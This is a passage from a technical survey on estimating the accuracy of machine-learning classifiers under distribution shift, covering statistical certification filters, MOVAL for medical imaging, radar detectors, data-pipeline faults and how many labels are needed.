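4. Choose a margin $m$, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and run a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances.

The two hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ \mu_T<\mu_S-m\qquad\qquad H_1:\ \mu_T\ge\mu_S-m$$

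The filter returns "suitable" if the test rejects $H_0$ and "inconclusive" otherwise. With too little data, it therefore returns "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary test for a difference would detect no problem.

The test limits false approvals to a chosen rate, usually 5%, if the predicted probabilities are calibrated on both source and target. If they overstate accuracy by $\delta_S$ on the source and $\delta_T$ on the target, the limit still holds with a corrected margin, $m'=m+\delta_S-\delta_T$. (The paper's formal definition of $\delta$ has the opposite sign from its proof, so following the definition would move the margin the wrong way.) Measuring $\delta_T$ requires target labels, so the guarantee depends on the same kind of assumption as the estimates in earlier sections.

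In tests on three WILDS datasets with $m=0$, the false-approval rate stayed below 5%. Among cases where accuracy had dropped, the filter approved 1.8% for satellite images from later years, 3.1% for cell images from new laboratory batches, and 0.2% for online comments grouped by the people they mention. Across nearly 29,000 tests on satellite images, it never approved a classifier whose accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points.

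That last result is less broad than it sounds, because the 29,000 tests combine 46 target datasets, many of them overlapping, with three training runs of one network and 210 ways of choosing the source data.

The zero margin also hides the effect of optimism. Suppose source accuracy is 90%, target accuracy is 84%, and the filter's average for the target is 87%, which is 3 points too high. With $m=0$, the filter compares 87% with 90% and rightly withholds approval. With $m=5$ points, the 87% average is above the 85% threshold, even though the true drop of 6 points exceeds the margin. If the predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the filter wrongly approves a little under half the time with 500 inputs on each side and almost always with 5,000, because more unlabelled data reduces the sampling error but not the bias. In an experiment with a 5-point margin, Pouget and colleagues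 found that miscalibration on the target raised the false-approval rate.

The choice of signals also affects how many bad cases a filter approves. On the later satellite images, a filter that used only the average logit approved 45% of the bad cases, while one that used only the classifier's confidence approved 1.1%. An engineer could not have foreseen this by checking calibration on the source data, because the confidence filter had the larger calibration error there, 0.116 compared with 0.081.

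### Medical images: accuracy is the easy part

If 2% of skin lesions are melanomas, a classifier that labels every lesion harmless is 98% accurate but finds no melanomas. Doctors often care more about sensitivity (the share of true cases that the classifier finds) or precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct).

Li and colleagues built a tool, MOVAL, that estimates these measures as well as accuracy. It calibrates each predicted class separately, so that a version based on ATC has one threshold per class, and then averages three such methods. They tested it on corrupted CIFAR images with unbalanced classes and on a skin-lesion classifier applied to seven datasets from other institutions. The MAEs, in percentage points, were:

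| Measure | Best earlier method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 |
| Sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision | 27.3 | 24.1 |

An accuracy estimate that is off by 3 points could support some decisions, but a clinic using a sensitivity estimate that is off by 16 points could not tell whether a classifier finds 80% of melanomas or 64%. Confident mistakes are again a likely reason for the larger error. MOVAL estimates missed cases from the probability left over for the classes the classifier did not predict, and usually divides that probability evenly among them. If there are seven classes and the classifier calls a melanoma harmless with 97% confidence, an even split of the remaining 3% among the other six classes adds only 0.005 to the estimated number of melanomas.

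The results were better for segmentation, where a network marks the outline of an organ or lesion on a scan. MOVAL's MAE for F1 was 3.4 points on heart scans and 7.7 on prostate and brain scans, each about half the best earlier method's. The brain test was fairly realistic because the network was trained on 88 scans from one scanner, and the targets included 565 scans from twelve others.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes of scanner or protocol where the patients are similar and the labelling standards are the same. They call it comparatively robust to changed class proportions, but the evidence is mixed. When the target contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, calibrating by class reduced the MAE from 27.0 points to 21.7, which is still very large. They say MOVAL can inform a decision but does not guarantee safety, and they recommend checking it against a small labelled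 sample when the shift is severe.

### Radar: a good alarm while class proportions hold

A radar detector at sea has to separate ships and buoys from the echoes of waves, which change with the weather. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* uses 71 recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, made over three days in four sea states. The researchers trained each of eight detectors on one recording and tested it on the other 70.

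One study graded error estimates by balanced MAE, which averages the absolute gap between estimated and true error within each band of true error, then gives every band equal weight. This suits an alarm, because a few severe failures count as much as many hours of low error. The study's two methods, POT and TPOT, make the same calculations as COT and its thresholded variant, COTT.

| Classes | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | POT | TPOT |
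|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.4 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

The confidence methods would have made poor alarms because they were least accurate when the detector was failing. POT and TPOT did very well, but like COT, they rely on class proportions staying the same, so they can miss a failure completely. Suppose 10% of the training echoes contained a target. On a busy night when 20% do, a fully confident detector that missed half of them would label 10% of echoes as targets, the same proportion as in training, and POT would estimate an error of zero.

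### When customers and data pipelines change together

A music service uses a classifier to predict which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening suddenly falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave, or a software fault may be replacing some customers' activity with zeros while their behaviour is unchanged. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, study the case where both happen at once.

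Mistaking a data fault for a real change in customer behavior can produce a worse estimate than ignoring the shift. When a simulated fault set recorded activity to zero for half the customers, the F1 estimate from importance weighting was off by 0.16, while the estimate that assumed no change was off by 0.09. Importance weighting treats the zeros as real inactivity, so it gives too much weight to past customers who really had stopped listening.

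Leest and colleagues instead reproduce each known fault on older, labelled data. They then reweight those data to resemble the current customers, using only information that the fault has not affected, and measure the classifier's accuracy on the result. They tested this on real tabular data with simulated faults. With missing values in the subscriber data, the MAE of the accuracy estimates was 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with their method. Over twelve other datasets, the corresponding MAEs were 3.4, 2.6 and 1.7. However, assuming no change gave slightly better estimates of the F1 score for a loan-default classifier with missing values.

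These results depend on someone having identified the faults. In a twelve-week simulation of the subscriber case, performance was worst in week 8, when it fell sharply as the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Even with the faults identified, the estimate did not show the drop, and the true labels arrived 37 days later.

The same simulation shows why engineers shouldn't use the size of a data fault as an alarm. In week 6, one fault removed the profile data of many customers, but repairing it would have helped little. A change in how the system recorded payment types did more damage.

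### What a few hundred labels can do

Labelling a random sample of $n$ target inputs gives an estimate with a 95% margin of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

where $e$ is the true error. At 50% error, the worst case, 100 labels give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 give about 5. The calculation assumes nothing about the shift, only that the sample is random and the labels are correct.

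A 95% margin of error is larger than the mean absolute error (MAE) of the same estimate, so it can't be compared directly with the averages in the tables above. An estimate from 100 random labels has an MAE of 4 points when the classifier's error rate is 50% and 2.4 points when it is 10%. Rosenfeld and Garg measured an MAE of 6.7 points for ATC, which is about what 35 random labels would give in the worst case, an error rate of 50%.

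Labels are especially efficient for detecting hard shifts. Suppose a classifier normally has an error of 10%, and an engineer labels 50 random inputs each week and investigates if the classifier got at least 10 wrong. A normal week has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. If the error rises to 30%, the engineer has a 96% chance of detecting the increase in the first week.

An engineer choosing between two classifiers needs labels only for the inputs where their predictions differ, because where the predictions agree, both classifiers are right or both are wrong. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of 2,000 target inputs, labeling those 200 is enough to determine which is more accurate on all 2,000.

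Certification takes more labels. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 90% on both the source and target data. About 280 labels then give an 80% chance of showing that accuracy has dropped by less than 5 points, with at most a 5% risk of false approval. A 3-point margin takes about 720 labels.

### When labels come too late or settle too little

Some labels are unavailable when the decision is due. A lender learns of a default months after granting the loan, and a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the charge. Spending more on labelling would not make these labels arrive sooner. Radar analysts cannot ask an unknown vessel to confirm its position, so they have to compare several sources afterwards. A hospital can never observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

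Labels that arrive quickly may not be a random sample. For example, frauds that customers report within a week could be the obvious ones that the classifier also catches.

People may also disagree about the right label, since whether an online comment is toxic, for example, is partly a matter of judgement. If reviewers mislabel 5% of comments at random, a two-class classifier with a true error of 10% will appear to have an error of 14% on average, and reviewing more comments will not correct this.

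### Adding a few labels to an unlabelled estimate

Where a small random sample is available, it can correct an unlabelled estimate instead of replacing it. Pouget and colleagues propose this for their filter: measure the overstatement $\delta_T$ on a few labelled target inputs and adjust the margin. For accuracy itself, the correction amounts to

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_T=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(x_i)}_{\text{unlabelled inputs}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(p(x_j)-c_j\big)}_{\text{labelled inputs}}$$

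Here $p(x)$ is the predicted probability that the classifier is right, and $c_j$ is 1 if the classifier is right on labelled input $j$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased even if $p$ is badly miscalibrated on the target data.

How much the unlabelled inputs help depends on $p$. Suppose target accuracy is 50%, and $p$ is 0.9 on half the inputs and 0.1 on the rest. With 100 labels and a very large unlabelled sample, the 95% margins are:

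| What is true on the target | Labels alone | Labels with unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ is calibrated | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| The classifier is right half the time in both groups | ±10 points | ±13 points |

In the first row, the corrected estimate with 100 labels is about as precise as an estimate from 280 labels alone. In the second row, the unlabelled estimate only adds noise, but the corrected estimate is still right on average.

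Pouget and colleagues left the margin uncorrected in their experiments, partly because a small labelled sample may not represent the target. Their formula also treats the measured $\delta_T$ as exact. With 100 labels, the standard error of $\delta_T$ would be 3 points in the first row and about 6 in the second, so the test would have to allow for that uncertainty to keep false approvals below 5%.
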